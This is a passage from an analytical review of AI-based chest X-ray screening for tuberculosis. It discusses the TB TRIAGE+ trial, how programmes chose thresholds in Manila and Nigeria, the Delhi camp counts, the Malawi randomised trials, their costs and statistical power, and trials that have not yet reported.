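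Each share in the formula should be measured among people with TB who reached the previous step, but programmes usually know only the share among everyone who reached it, most of whom don't have TB. The steps also affect one another. A low threshold finds more cases, but it can overload the laboratory and delay results until some patients have moved away. The formula also ignores the people an untreated patient would have infected, so it understates the benefit of early treatment.

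### The TB TRIAGE+ trial

The TB TRIAGE+ study measured most of these steps in one population. *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology* (Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 20,023 adults in rural Lesotho and a semi-rural part of South Africa. Fewer than 8% had a cough, fever, weight loss or night sweats, and 23% were living with HIV.

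The largest measured loss came before anyone had an X-ray. Of 32,083 adults in the households that the teams visited, 36% did not take part, nearly all because they were absent. Nobody who was present and eligible refused. The counts imply that about 56% of men took part, compared with 70% of women. Men usually have more TB, so attendance among people with TB was probably slightly lower than the overall 64%. If men had twice women's rate of TB, it would be about 62%. A bigger worry is that absent adults may differ in ways nobody recorded, such as by working away from home in mines or on building sites.

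The researchers wanted to know whether a cheap blood test could reduce the number of Xpert tests. The test measures C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises when the body is inflamed. They compared two strategies:

- **CAD alone:** everyone who scores above a threshold has an Xpert test.
- **CAD plus CRP:** people with very high scores go straight to Xpert. People with middling scores have the blood test first, and go on to Xpert only if their CRP is raised.

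The researchers applied both strategies to every participant and ran an Xpert test if either strategy required one. This let them compare the strategies in the same people, which takes far fewer participants than assigning whole villages to one or the other.

The researchers had to reset the CAD thresholds early in the trial because scores depended heavily on the X-ray equipment. The South African team used a stationary machine on a trailer, while the team in Lesotho used a portable one. To find new thresholds with about 90% sensitivity, the researchers used data from earlier surveys that had similar machines but different populations. The threshold for the South African site was based on a survey in Lesotho, and the threshold for the Lesotho site was based on a study in South Africa.

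With these thresholds, CAD alone flagged 9.3% of participants in South Africa and 30.2% in Lesotho. If the software had flagged people in Lesotho at the South African rate, the team there would have needed about 2,700 fewer Xpert tests. Equipment may not explain the whole difference. Participants in Lesotho were older (median age 46, compared with 35), and 9.5% had worked as miners, compared with 1.3% in South Africa. But past TB, which also raises scores, was twice as common in South Africa.

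| | CAD alone | CAD plus CRP |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, out of 73 | 69 | 60 |
| Cost per person screened | $20 | $22 |
| Cost per case found | $5,454 | $7,486 |

Adding the blood test to CAD lowered the share of cases found by 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 23.0). It also made screening more expensive, because the blood test cost more than it saved on Xpert tests. CAD alone is the better of the two strategies, at least in communities like these.

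CAD found 95% of the 73 cases that at least one of the strategies found, but its share of all TB cases is unknown because people with low scores never had an Xpert test. Used alone, CAD flagged 4,491 people, of whom 72 (1.6%) had confirmed TB. Three of those 72 cases are missing from the table because they lacked data for the other strategy. The 1.6% is well below the 5% that WHO's 2025 targets require, so a positive Xpert result was harder to trust in this programme.

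The researchers also estimated that giving everyone an Xpert test would have cost $6,961 per case found, compared with $5,454 for CAD alone. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap considerably, and testing everyone would have found more cases. Scott and colleagues modeled a lower cost for CAD, $3,745 per case found and treated, but they assumed that 1% of people had TB. In TB TRIAGE+, CAD alone found TB in 0.4% of people.

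The cost per case found also differs from the cost per extra person treated. If 90% of the people found start treatment and half of those would have been treated in time anyway, $5,454 becomes about $12,000. The half is the guess from the example above, so the $12,000 is only a rough estimate.

### From a positive test to treatment

Few people in TB TRIAGE+ dropped out at the sputum stage. Of 5,405 people who needed an Xpert test, 114 had no result, and only 46 of those couldn't produce sputum. Other programmes lose a much larger share at this stage. *Iterative evaluation of mobile computer-assisted digital chest x-ray screening for TB* reports that in a mobile screening project in Ogun State, Nigeria, 15% of the people who needed a test could not cough up a sample on the spot. In the household study in Khayelitsha, 40% could not. Some of this variation may come from differences in what staff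 accept as a sample. Accepting poor samples reduces losses at this stage, but Xpert then misses cases at the next.

The trial identified 78 people with TB at enrolment, including two outside the main comparison. Fifty-six days later, 70 of them (90%) were on treatment. Four had a referral but were not on treatment, three had no recorded referral and one had refused. This is a good result, but the trial's staff contacted patients again after eight weeks, and a routine programme may do worse.

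Another 35 people had a "trace" result, meaning Xpert detected a very small amount of the bacterium's DNA. The trial did not count them as cases, but staff referred them for further tests. By day 56, twenty-one of them had tested positive a second time and started treatment, and seven more had started treatment without a second positive test. Following up trace results raised the number of people on treatment from 70 to 98, an increase of 40%. By comparison, raising the software's sensitivity from 90% to 100% would have found at most 11% more cases.

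Some of the people treated may not have had active TB. The researchers tried to grow the bacterium from the sputum of 48 people who had a positive or trace result but no symptoms. They succeeded for 15 and failed for 31, while the other two samples were contaminated or grew a different bacterium. Culture can miss early disease, so some of the 31 may well have had TB. But the bacterium's DNA can also remain after past TB, and 14 of the 35 people with trace results had had TB before. The trial can't show how many people took months of TB drugs they didn't need.

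Some people with TB may also have gone untreated because they lacked a positive test. Staff suspected TB in 102 people based on symptoms or the X-ray alone. None of the 86 people the team reached at day 56 had started treatment, although doctors in many clinics treat such patients without laboratory confirmation. Reither and colleagues think their records overstate the number of suspected cases, because study doctors often revised the first assessment.

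Every participant had a CAD reading, so the trial cannot show what CAD added. A group whose X-rays were read by radiologists would have shown whether the software did better, and a group with no screening would have shown how many of the 98 people would have reached treatment anyway. In other health checks during the visit, staff found raised blood pressure in 2,365 people and newly diagnosed 61 with HIV. If those people got good care, much of the health benefit of the visits may have been unrelated to TB.

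### Choosing a threshold when tests are limited

The TB TRIAGE+ researchers chose thresholds to reach a certain sensitivity. The project in Tondo, Manila, based its first threshold on the share of people its radiologists had referred, then adjusted it for the laboratory's capacity. According to Min, the laboratory could take about 30 CAD referrals a day, while the team X-rayed up to 87 people, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. Referrals soon exceeded that limit, so the team raised the threshold from 25 to 28. The team later raised it to 32 to use its tests more efficiently, and also bought two more Xpert machines.

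Speed mattered as much as volume. Many people in Tondo move around for work, some to jobs at the port, and staff worried they would not find patients again if results came late. A threshold that is too low sends more people for testing, which can delay results, so a programme can lose cases as well as spend more money.

The yield was 2.3% at a threshold of 25, 4.9% at 28 and 4.2% at 32. The first figure means little because it rests on two cases among 88 people. Most of the drop from 4.9% to 4.2% probably did not come from the higher threshold. Before raising the threshold from 28 to 32, the team checked the Xpert results of people who had scored between the two. A threshold of 32 would have saved 402 tests and missed 7 of 340 cases (2%), lowering the yield from 4.9% to 4.8%. The rest of the drop must have another cause, such as a change in who came for screening.

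The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests and missed 88 of the 340 cases, which the team considered unacceptable. Whether that threshold suits other programmes depends on which resources are scarce. The table uses the Tondo data to estimate how many people a screening team would have to X-ray to fill 30 test slots a day, and how many cases those tests would find.

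| Threshold | Cases missed, out of 340 | X-rays a day to fill 30 slots | Cases found a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | – | 92 | 4.6 |
| 32 | 7 | 112 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 26 | 163 | 7.4 |
| 60 | 88 | 320 | 11.8 |

If tests are the only limit, the highest threshold finds the most cases, because each test goes to someone more likely to have TB. But the Tondo team couldn't X-ray 320 people a day. With 90 X-rays a day, it would find about 3.3 cases at a threshold of 60 and about 4.5 at a threshold of 28. The low threshold is clearly better for a team like this one, as long as the laboratory can keep up. A programme with plenty of X-ray capacity but few Xpert cartridges might reasonably choose a much higher threshold, though it would send home many people with TB whom it had already X-rayed.

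All these figures leave out cases with scores below 28, because the project tested people with low scores only if they had symptoms or a radiologist was concerned, so the true number of missed cases is higher at every threshold.

In the Nigerian project, referrals greatly exceeded testing capacity. During its first eight screening events, the project tested people who scored 40 or more, who made up 41% of those screened. Including people referred for symptoms, an average of 96 people a day needed a test, but the project's two machines could run only 32 tests a day. Staff sent the overflow to local laboratories, and over 35% of samples missed the 48-hour target or went off-site for testing. Power cuts also caused errors in 6% of tests, which staff had to repeat.

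Such adjustments seem to be common. Creswell and colleagues, many of whom ran or supported CAD programmes themselves, report that users valued being able to change the threshold within a single campaign to suit local testing capacity. This is an advantage over human readers, who find it hard to adjust their strictness by a set amount. But it also makes a programme's sensitivity depend partly on its laboratory budget. A product that reached 90% sensitivity in an accuracy study may be running at 75% in a district with too few test cartridges, and the district would have no easy way to notice.

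### How CAD changed the work of staff

Before the Tondo project introduced CAD, radiologists read every X-ray and decided whose sputum to test. Afterwards the software made most of these decisions, and radiologists read only the images that scored above the threshold. About three months after the change, Phillips, Galvan and colleagues (2026) interviewed project staff, local doctors and people who had come for screening for their paper *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*.

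Staff said the software let them screen more people and spend less time on paperwork. People with a low score and no symptoms could leave without waiting for a radiologist. These are impressions rather than measurements, and most of the researchers worked for MSF, which ran the project, or for its research partner Epicentre. But their account is plausible, since roughly two thirds of the images no longer needed a radiologist. The disadvantage is that nobody checked those images for other diseases.

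Radiologists still felt responsible for patients whose referral they no longer decided, and some wanted to overrule scores they thought were wrong. One staff member wanted to test certain people who scored below the threshold, but conceded that this might use too many resources. Another, quoted by Min, was glad that a radiologist could disagree with the software and refer the patient anyway. If staff overrule the software, accuracy depends on both the software and the reader, and most of the studies behind WHO's recommendation did not measure this combined accuracy.

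Radiologists had the opposite problem when the software flagged an X-ray that looked normal to them. They had to write a report on it, and one admitted to sometimes ticking a finding on the form without agreeing with it. The patient's record then contains an abnormality that no human reader saw, and a doctor who later consults the record could easily mistake that finding for an independent second opinion.

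Staff trusted the software more as they saw Xpert results broken down by score and learned that they could change the threshold. These results were a reasonable basis for trusting high scores but a weaker one for trusting low scores, because few people who scored below the threshold were tested.

Some staff also accepted missed cases because they thought the patients would probably come back if their illness got worse. That may be true, but if most missed patients soon reach a clinic by themselves, then most of the patients found by screening would have done so too, and $u$ in the formula is small. A programme that treats missed cases as minor delays therefore can't count every case it finds as a full gain.

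People who came for screening knew little about the software, and many trusted it because it was "high-tech". Some believed it checked for every illness and that a low score meant they were healthy. Someone with a persistent cough and a low score might then put off seeing a doctor, a harm none of these programmes measured. One woman was confused because her X-ray was negative but her sputum test was positive.

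### What the Delhi programme's counts leave out

Delhi's programme was about eight times the size of TB TRIAGE+. Between July 2025 and March 2026, it held 3,566 screening camps in schools, community halls and similar places across 349 slum clusters. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) gives these counts from a paper by the programme's researchers:

| Step | People | Share of previous step |
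|---|---|---|
| Estimated population of the clusters | 1,830,000 | – |
| Had a chest X-ray | 168,568 | 9% |
| Flagged by the software | 18,377 | 11% |
| Completed an Xpert-type test | 16,866 | 92% |
| Confirmed TB | 877 | 5% |

Follow-up after the X-ray was high for a programme of this size. The researchers credit this to collecting sputum at the camps and using an existing network to transport the samples. But about 1,500 flagged people did not complete a test. If TB was as common among them as among those tested, the programme missed about 80 cases at this step.

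Far more people never had an X-ray. The population estimate presumably includes children, whom the programme did not screen, so coverage of adults was higher than 9% but still much lower than the 64% in TB TRIAGE+. The camps may have drawn people who already felt ill, or people who had time to attend during the day, but the counts are not enough to tell which.

Delhi's TB prevalence allows a rough check on the later steps. The Union, one of the organisations running the programme, gives it as 747 per 100,000 in *Accelerating an end to TB in urban India*. At that rate, about 1,260 of the people screened would have had TB, and the programme found 877 of them, or 70%. The illustrative shares for CAD, sputum and Xpert at the start of this section also multiply to 70%. The match is partly luck, since TB is probably more common in the slums than in Delhi as a whole, which would mean the programme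 found a smaller share.

The number of people who started treatment is less certain. The Union says the project identified more than 800 people with TB and linked them to treatment, but it gives no exact count and doesn't say how many completed treatment.

Even a full count would not show what would have happened without the programme. If clinics would have diagnosed 600 of the 877 people within a few months anyway, the programme got 277 additional people treated and the other 600 treated sooner. If clinics would have diagnosed only 200, it got 677 additional people treated, but its reported numbers would be the same.

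A comparison group would help tell these cases apart. With 349 clusters, the programme could have chosen at random which ones to screen first and then compared the total number of people treated for TB in the two groups. The total has to include patients diagnosed in ordinary clinics, because otherwise a programme that merely moved diagnoses from clinics to camps would look like a success.

Comparing totals would also pick up effects that a count of cases found in the camps misses. Camps might prompt people with a cough to visit a clinic, which would add cases to the clinic's records. They might also take health workers away from finding TB in other ways.

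### People flagged without confirmed TB

Most people the software flags do not have confirmed TB. In Delhi, almost 16,000 people had a flagged X-ray and then a test that did not confirm the disease. They aren't counted in the formula for extra people treated, but a screening programme has to decide what to do with them.

The best evidence on what happens to people with a flagged X-ray but no laboratory evidence of TB comes from a survey in Zambia and South Africa. In *Clinical outcomes of participants of a TB prevalence survey*, Ruperez, Busang and colleagues (2025) identified 254 such people, who had scored at least 70 on an older version of CAD4TB, and managed to follow up 162 of them after a median of nine months.

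Ten of the 162 had developed TB by then, a rate of about 7% a year (95% confidence interval 3.8% to 13.3%). Five had a positive Xpert result at the follow-up visit. The other five had already started TB treatment, and the researchers did not know whether a laboratory had confirmed their disease. In some of the ten, the software may have detected early TB before the sputum tests could. Others may have caught TB after the first X-ray.

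The researchers classified 43% of the group as having got worse or stayed abnormal. Another 40% improved, with a clearly lower score and no symptoms. The 43% includes anyone whose score started at 85 or above and stayed there, even if they felt well. Of the 162 people, 65% had had TB before, and permanent scars could explain many of the persistently high scores.

The researchers never followed up nearly a third of the 254 people, mostly because they couldn't find them at home. The people they missed may have been healthier than the others and out at work, or some may have died. Three people in Zambia are known to have died before follow-up.

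Some high scores reflect other illnesses. Two radiologists who examined high-scoring X-rays from the same survey most often found fluid, thickening or calcium deposits around the lungs, followed by enlarged hearts. People with these conditions might benefit from screening even though they don't have TB, but only if the programme can refer them to suitable care; otherwise they just get a worrying result. Creswell and colleagues also warn that when a high score has no laboratory confirmation, some doctors may rely on it too much and diagnose TB that isn't there, while others may distrust the software and overlook real cases.

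Following up these people may be a cheap way to find TB. Ruperez and colleagues found one new case for every 16 people they followed up, or one for every 32 counting only positive Xpert results. The programme in Delhi X-rayed 192 people for each case it found. The comparison is rough, because the survey took place in communities with high rates of TB and HIV and followed up only people with very high scores. But a programme already has the names and X-rays of the people it flagged, and a second visit costs far less than another round of camps.

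## The Malawi randomised trial and the trials now under way

TB TRIAGE+ couldn't show what CAD added to ordinary care, because Reither and colleagues used it on every participant. To find out, researchers have to assign people at random either to CAD or to the care they would otherwise get. MacPherson, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough*, did this in Malawi, in a trial they called PROSPECT. (Peter MacPherson, its first author, is not the Macpherson of the household study in Khayelitsha.)

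### Three groups in a Blantyre clinic

The trial took place at Bangwe Health Centre, a public clinic in a crowded part of the city of Blantyre, where nearly one adult in five has HIV. Between November 2018 and November 2019, research assistants recruited 1,462 adults who had come to the clinic with a cough, and a computer assigned each of them to one of three groups:

- Usual care. The clinic's own staff saw these patients and could order an HIV test, sputum microscopy or Xpert if they thought it necessary.
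- HIV testing. Study staff offered a mouth-swab HIV test and walked anyone who tested positive over to the HIV clinic. The clinic's staff then took over, as in the first group.
- HIV testing plus CAD and Xpert. Study staff also offered a chest X-ray, which CAD4TB version 5 scored on the spot. Anyone who scored 45 or more had an Xpert test, and the clinic's TB officer started treatment if it was positive.

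On day 56, staff checked the health records of participants in every group and tested their sputum with Xpert, microscopy and culture. This is a strength, because it can reveal cases that each kind of care had missed.

The main outcome was the time until a participant started TB treatment, which belongs to the fourth of Fryback and Thornbury's six levels. Deaths, quality of life and cost, which belong to the top two levels, were secondary outcomes.

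| | Usual care | HIV testing | HIV testing, CAD and Xpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 473 | 492 | 497 |
| Started TB treatment before day 56 | 5 (1.1%) | 8 (1.6%) | 15 (3.0%) |
| Median days to treatment, among those treated | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Started treatment on the first day | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Undiagnosed or untreated TB on day 56 | 2 of 382 | 4 of 414 | 2 of 410 |
| Undiagnosed or untreated HIV on day 56 | 10 of 377 | 2 of 414 | 1 of 415 |
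| Deaths by day 56 | 3 of 420 | 3 of 450 | 4 of 450 |
| Average quality-of-life score on day 56 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

### More people treated, and sooner

Three times as many people started TB treatment in the CAD group as in usual care. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly people in the two groups started treatment, was 2.86 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 7.87). People who started treatment in the CAD group typically did so one day after arriving, compared with 11 days in usual care.

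These results favour CAD, but they rest on 20 people. If 14 people in the CAD group had started treatment instead of 15, the lower end of the interval would have been about 0.96, and the result would not have been statistically significant. The median of 11 days comes from only five patients. It also leaves out everyone with TB who got no treatment, so it is a poor measure of delays in usual care as a whole.

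Two of the five people treated in usual care had no laboratory confirmation, while everyone treated in the other two groups did. Counting only confirmed cases, the comparison is 15 against 3. But if the two unconfirmed patients did have TB, their clinicians got them treated without a positive test, and this count excludes those successes of usual care.

PROSPECT can also be used to estimate $u$, the share of treated people who would otherwise have missed timely treatment, which the earlier example guessed was 0.50. If "timely" means within 56 days, the hazard ratio of 2.86 implies that $u$ is about 0.65, with a range from 0.04 to 0.87. The people in this trial were already at a clinic with a cough. The share is probably higher among people whom a screening team finds at home with no symptoms, since they had no immediate reason to see a doctor.

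### How much was due to CAD

Isolating the effect of CAD and Xpert requires comparing the CAD group with the group that got only HIV testing, rather than with the usual-care group. The CAD group also got HIV testing, which could by itself lead to more TB treatment, because a clinician who learns that a patient has HIV has more reason to look for TB.

In that comparison, 15 people started treatment, compared with 8, and the hazard ratio was 1.89 (0.80 to 4.46). The best estimate is that CAD and Xpert nearly doubled the rate of starting treatment, but the data are also compatible with a modest reduction or a more than fourfold increase. The corresponding estimate of $u$ is 0.47, with a range from below zero to 0.78.

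Even this comparison doesn't isolate the software's effect. Staff in the CAD group tested sputum according to a fixed rule, while clinicians in the other groups tested whom they chose. The software flagged 305 of the 448 people who had an X-ray, or 68%. MacPherson and colleagues point out that usual care would have tested a similar share of patients if clinicians had consistently followed Malawi's national guidelines. The gain in treatment may therefore come mostly from a study team ensuring that people with a cough had a sputum test. A fourth group, in which everyone with a cough had an Xpert test and nobody had an X-ray, would have separated the effect of the software from that of consistent testing.

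Such a group might also have been cheaper. CAD spared 143 people a sputum test, which at about $15 per test would save roughly $2,100. But the 448 X-rays cost $10.98 each, or about $4,900 in total. At these prices, CAD saves money only if at least 73% of the people X-rayed can skip the sputum test, and in PROSPECT 32% could. A clinic with too few Xpert machines might still prefer CAD, because staff can X-ray many people quickly and keep the tests for those with high scores.

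A newer version of CAD4TB would probably have flagged fewer people in Blantyre and saved money on tests. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* reports on 9,914 people screened in rural South Africa, where version 5 cleared fewer people without TB than a radiologist did at the same sensitivity, while version 6 was comparable to the radiologist. A newer version wouldn't necessarily have led to more treatment in Blantyre, because the threshold of 45 was already low enough to flag most patients, and a clinic finds extra cases through better specificity only if it uses the spare tests on other people.

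### Why the trial was too small

MacPherson and colleagues expected 17% of participants to start TB treatment, based on an earlier study in Blantyre. That would have been about 80 people in the usual-care group, enough to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 1.5. Only five people in that group started treatment. The researchers suspect that TB in the city had fallen because of wider HIV treatment, previous screening campaigns and preventive drugs.

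The two groups that got HIV testing had only 23 treatment starts between them, so the hazard ratio would have had to be about 3.2 for the trial to have the same 80% chance of detecting a difference. If CAD and Xpert doubled the rate of treatment, a trial this size would detect the effect only about 40% of the time. Confirming the difference PROSPECT observed between these groups would take roughly 1,800 people in each, nearly four times as many as it had.

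The figures for deaths are even less informative. Four people died in the CAD group and three in the usual care group, a ratio of 1.24 with an interval from 0.28 to 5.53. This result is consistent with a treatment that cuts deaths by two thirds or one that triples them, so it isn't evidence that CAD doesn't save lives.

A rough calculation suggests that PROSPECT was too small to detect any likely effect on deaths. About ten more people started treatment in the CAD group than in the usual-care group. If one in ten of those extra people would have died within eight weeks without treatment, and treatment saved all of them, the CAD group would have had one fewer death. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of deaths, from 0.7% to 0.35%, a trial would need about 6,700 people per group. To detect a more believable reduction of a fifth, it would need about 50,000 per group.

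### The missing cases in usual care

On day 56, staff tested everyone they could reach and found two people with undiagnosed TB in each group. This result is harder to explain, because if CAD found ten people whom usual care would have missed, the usual-care group should have had about ten similar people, most of them still undiagnosed and untreated.

Adding the people who started treatment to those with undiagnosed TB gives 7 cases in usual care, 12 with HIV testing and 17 with CAD. Random assignment should have put similar numbers of people with TB in each group. There are several ways to account for the gap:

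- By chance, the CAD group may have contained more people with TB from the start. A gap as large as 7 against 17 would arise about one time in twenty between groups with equal rates of TB. In that case, some of the difference in treatment has nothing to do with CAD.
- Some of the Xpert results may have been false positives. If Xpert wrongly gave a positive result for 1 in 100 people without TB, the 279 tests in the CAD group would have produced two or three.
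- Nearly a fifth of the usual-care group had no TB result on day 56. If people with untreated TB were especially likely to be among them, the trial undercounted the cases that usual care missed, and CAD did better than the day-56 figures suggest.

MacPherson and colleagues say the reason is unclear and may be chance. That is reasonable with so few cases, but it weakens their conclusion that CAD with HIV testing made TB diagnosis more complete. The evidence on HIV is much firmer. The rate of undiagnosed or untreated infection was 2.7% in usual care, compared with 0.2% in the CAD group and 0.5% in the group with HIV testing alone.

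### Quality of life and cost

Participants rated their health on a standard questionnaire that gives a score of 1 for full health. After adjusting for starting scores, the CAD group and the group that got only HIV testing each scored 0.03 higher than the usual care group on day 56. The difference between the CAD and HIV testing groups was −0.002, so there is no sign that CAD and Xpert improved quality of life beyond what HIV testing did.

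It isn't clear that HIV testing improved the score through treatment either. A gain of 0.03 across about 450 people adds up to 13.5 points. Compared with usual care, the HIV-testing group had only nine more people who started HIV drugs and three more who started TB drugs. To account for the whole gain, those 12 people would have had to improve by an average of more than one point each, when the average participant already scored almost 0.8. Some of the gain may be due to relief at a negative HIV test, chance, or better ratings from people who knew they had received extra attention.

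The cost analysis uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in full health or a longer period in poorer health.

| Compared with usual care | HIV testing | HIV testing, CAD and Xpert |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per participant | $3.58 | $19.92 |
| Cost per QALY gained | $901 | $4,620 |
| Probability of being cost-effective at $400 per QALY | 3.0% | 0% |
| Probability of being cost-effective at $800 per QALY | 36.2% | 0% |
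| Probability of being cost-effective at $1,200 per QALY | 83.9% | 0% |

The thresholds are one, two and three times Malawi's annual income per person. Halving the price of an X-ray to about $5 reduced the cost only to $3,600 per QALY. The table makes CAD look more cost-effective than it was, because the gain shown for the whole package came from HIV testing alone. Adding CAD and Xpert to HIV testing cost another $16.34 per participant and produced no measurable gain in QALYs.

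More accurate software would not have changed this result. Even if it had flagged only the people with TB, so that sputum tests cost almost nothing, the package would still have cost about $3,100 per QALY because of the HIV testing and X-rays.

But the 0% applies only to the eight weeks of the trial. Someone who would have died on the first day but instead lived in full health until day 56 counts as a gain of just 0.15 QALYs, even if they live another 30 years. Nearly all the cost of screening comes at the start, while most of the benefit of TB treatment comes after the trial's eight weeks.

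The cost-effectiveness result could be quite different over a longer period. Compared with HIV testing alone, CAD and Xpert led to about 14 more treatment starts per 1,000 participants, at a cost of roughly $1,200 for each extra person treated. This would be worthwhile at the $1,200 threshold if each of those people gained about one QALY over their lifetime, or about three at the $400 threshold. Earlier treatment might plausibly give a 34-year-old, the average age in this group, one QALY and perhaps three. However, the calculation assumes that the observed difference in treatment starts, 15 against 8, is accurate, and the trial could not rule out a true difference of zero.

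The $1,200 figure is about a tenth of the rough $12,000 estimate for community screening in TB TRIAGE+. PROSPECT tested people who already had a cough, and about 4% of its Xpert tests were positive, compared with 1.6% of people flagged in TB TRIAGE+.

*Potential health impacts and costs of active case finding* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) modelled the longer-term effects of TB screening in Blantyre, though not of CAD specifically. Screening whole neighbourhoods added an estimated 3.3 years to the life expectancy of people with TB. It cost about $700 for each year of healthy life saved, or $400 if programmes screened only the half of the population at highest risk. Both figures would pass PROSPECT's highest threshold, but neither passed in the main analysis, where Kim and colleagues used thresholds for Malawi that were below $400.

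MacPherson and colleagues conclude that CAD with HIV testing could improve diagnosis quickly and efficiently if health services used it widely. They also report that CAD was not cost-effective over eight weeks, and they call for larger trials and longer economic analyses. Longer follow-up would be difficult with their design. Staff tested everyone on day 56 and could hardly have left the people who tested positive untreated, so the usual-care group stopped being a fair comparison then. The trial did not measure how many people the participants infected.

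### CAD for hospital patients with HIV

A second randomised trial in Malawi included many more deaths. *Enhanced Tuberculosis Diagnosis With Computer-aided Chest X-ray and Urine Lipoarabinomannan in Adults* (Burke, Nyirenda and colleagues, 2024) studied 415 people with HIV who had just been admitted to Zomba Central Hospital. On randomly chosen days, new patients got an X-ray read by CAD4TB version 6 and two urine tests that detect a component of the TB bacterium. Patients whose X-rays scored 60 or more also had an Xpert test if they could cough up sputum. On the other days, patients got whatever tests their clinicians ordered.

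With the extra tests, 22.2% of patients started TB treatment in hospital, compared with 11.5% in usual care (risk ratio 1.92, 95% confidence interval 1.20 to 3.08). Within 56 days, 54 of 207 patients had died with the extra tests and 52 of 208 in usual care. The hazard ratio for death was 1.05 (0.72 to 1.53), so the extra tests are unlikely to have reduced the hazard of death by more than about 28%.

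CAD probably contributed little to the increase in treatment. Burke and colleagues attribute most of the increase to one of the urine tests, Determine-LAM. In the group with extra tests, 97% of patients had it, compared with only 38% in usual care. Twenty-nine of the study team's Determine-LAM tests were positive. CAD gave 102 of 200 patients a score of 60 or more, and 67 of those had an Xpert test, but only seven Xpert tests were positive. Many of these patients probably had TB outside the lungs or lung damage from other illnesses, so CAD had little chance to help.

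Some of the extra treatment may also have gone to people without TB. The two urine tests detect the same substance but rarely agreed, and only three patients were positive on both. Sputum cultures found four cases in each group. Sputum culture misses TB that is only outside the lungs, so some of the extra patients surely had the disease, but nobody knows how many. Both Malawian trials used starting treatment as a surrogate endpoint, which indicates a benefit only if the patient has TB.

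The extra tests seemed to matter most when clinicians had not suspected TB. Among those patients, the share treated rose from 8.2% to 19.7%, compared with a rise from 19.4% to 27.1% among patients whose clinicians already suspected it. That would make sense if a test helps mainly by changing a doctor's mind, but the groups are too small to be sure that the effect differed.

The trial could have missed a real reduction in deaths. Suppose all of the extra 10.7% of patients treated had TB, and treatment cut their risk of dying from 40% to 20%. Overall mortality would fall by only about two percentage points, well within the trial's uncertainty. The planners knew this. The trial's protocol, *Design and protocol for a cluster randomised trial of enhanced diagnostics*, described the result for deaths as closer to Phase 2 than Phase 3, meaning preliminary rather than decisive.

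### Trials without results yet

Several newer trials are much larger than the two in Malawi, but none has deaths as its main outcome. The EVALUATE trial in Viet Nam, registered as NCT06401434, enrolled 23,835 adults at 80 community screening events. A radiologist read every X-ray at half of the events, chosen at random, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of CAD-based Triage for CXR Interpretation During TB Screening*. At the other half, Lunit's software first removed the X-rays that scored below 20, and the radiologist read the rest. The researchers will compare how many X-rays the radiologists called abnormal and how many people had TB confirmed by Xpert.

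EVALUATE tests the step between the X-ray and the sputum test. Everyone in the trial gets an X-ray and a radiologist is present at every event, so it can't show whether screening with CAD is better than no screening. When the organisers tried the method on old X-rays, it cut the number that radiologists had to read by 69% and follow-on tests by 30%, while TB detection fell by only 0.2%. The trial can show whether these results hold when radiologists know that software has already removed the clearest images, since they might become quicker to call the remaining ones abnormal.

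The trial is large enough to detect a 30% drop in abnormal readings, but it may be too small to show that the software misses few cases. If 1% of people screened had confirmed TB, each group would have about 120 cases, and the trial could not rule out a loss of about a fifth of them. "No significant difference" in TB detection would then be only weak evidence that the method is safe, for the same reason that similar death counts in PROSPECT do little to show that CAD is useless.

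CenterWatch lists EVALUATE as completed, with an end date of April 2025. The sponsor's list of *Peer-reviewed publications* includes entries from 2026 but not EVALUATE's results.

A Chinese trial, NCT06963606, tests whether CAD helps doctors diagnose TB sooner. Its registry entry, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection Chest X-Ray Screening for Improving Tuberculosis Diagnostic Yield*, gives a start date of September 2025 and an end date of December 2027. The researchers plan to enrol 22,000 patients with respiratory symptoms at township clinics in Yichang, Hubei province. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, doctors in clinics assigned to CAD read the X-ray, then see the software's result and make the final decision on further tests. In the other clinics, doctors decide without the software.

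*AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of AI-read X-rays in Yichang's county and township clinics. Such a study can't show how much the software helps in practice, because doctors can ignore a correct warning, and patients whose X-rays they misread may get a diagnosis elsewhere soon afterwards. The trial can measure the combined effect of both, because the researchers will take the date of diagnosis from the TB reporting system. The comparison group will show how soon patients get a diagnosis without CAD.

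The trial accepts only patients who can complete the laboratory tests, so it may underestimate how many people drop out at that stage in ordinary care. It also can't show whether earlier diagnosis leads to better health.

In Brazil, the LuAna trial is testing AI software that helps general practitioners read chest X-rays. Nine cities switch to the software one after another in random order. The main outcome is whether the doctors' readings agree with those of expert radiologists, so the trial still measures accuracy despite the random assignment. It also covers several lung and heart abnormalities rather than TB alone. In *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) expect to publish results by January 2027.

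A trial in rural Guangxi, in southern China, is the only one designed to measure whether screening with CAD reduces TB in the population. The researchers randomly assigned 23 townships to a single round of screening or to usual care. Staff use vans with X-ray machines and CAD to screen people at high risk, such as those over 65, and test sputum from anyone with symptoms or an abnormal image. In the third year, the researchers survey both groups of townships to measure how common TB is. Syfrah, which republishes registry entries, lists the trial as still recruiting, although the researchers wrote in the protocol that they expected results after April 2025.

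A fall in TB would be stronger evidence of benefit than any count of cases found. But it would be evidence for the whole package of vans, X-rays, software and Xpert, and would not show whether a human reader could have replaced the software. The trial may also miss a worthwhile effect, because the researchers designed it to detect a halving of TB, from 300 to 150 cases per 100,000 high-risk people, after one round of screening. In an earlier trial in Viet Nam, testing communities with Xpert every year for three years reduced TB by about 40%.

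## What trials of a more accurate TB test showed about deaths

Only two small randomised trials have reported what happened to patients after CAD. There is much more evidence on Xpert, the follow-up test for people CAD flags, because researchers spent years comparing it with sputum microscopy, the test it replaced. In microscopy, a technician looks for the bacterium in a sputum sample. This method misses many cases, and patients often have to bring several samples over several days.

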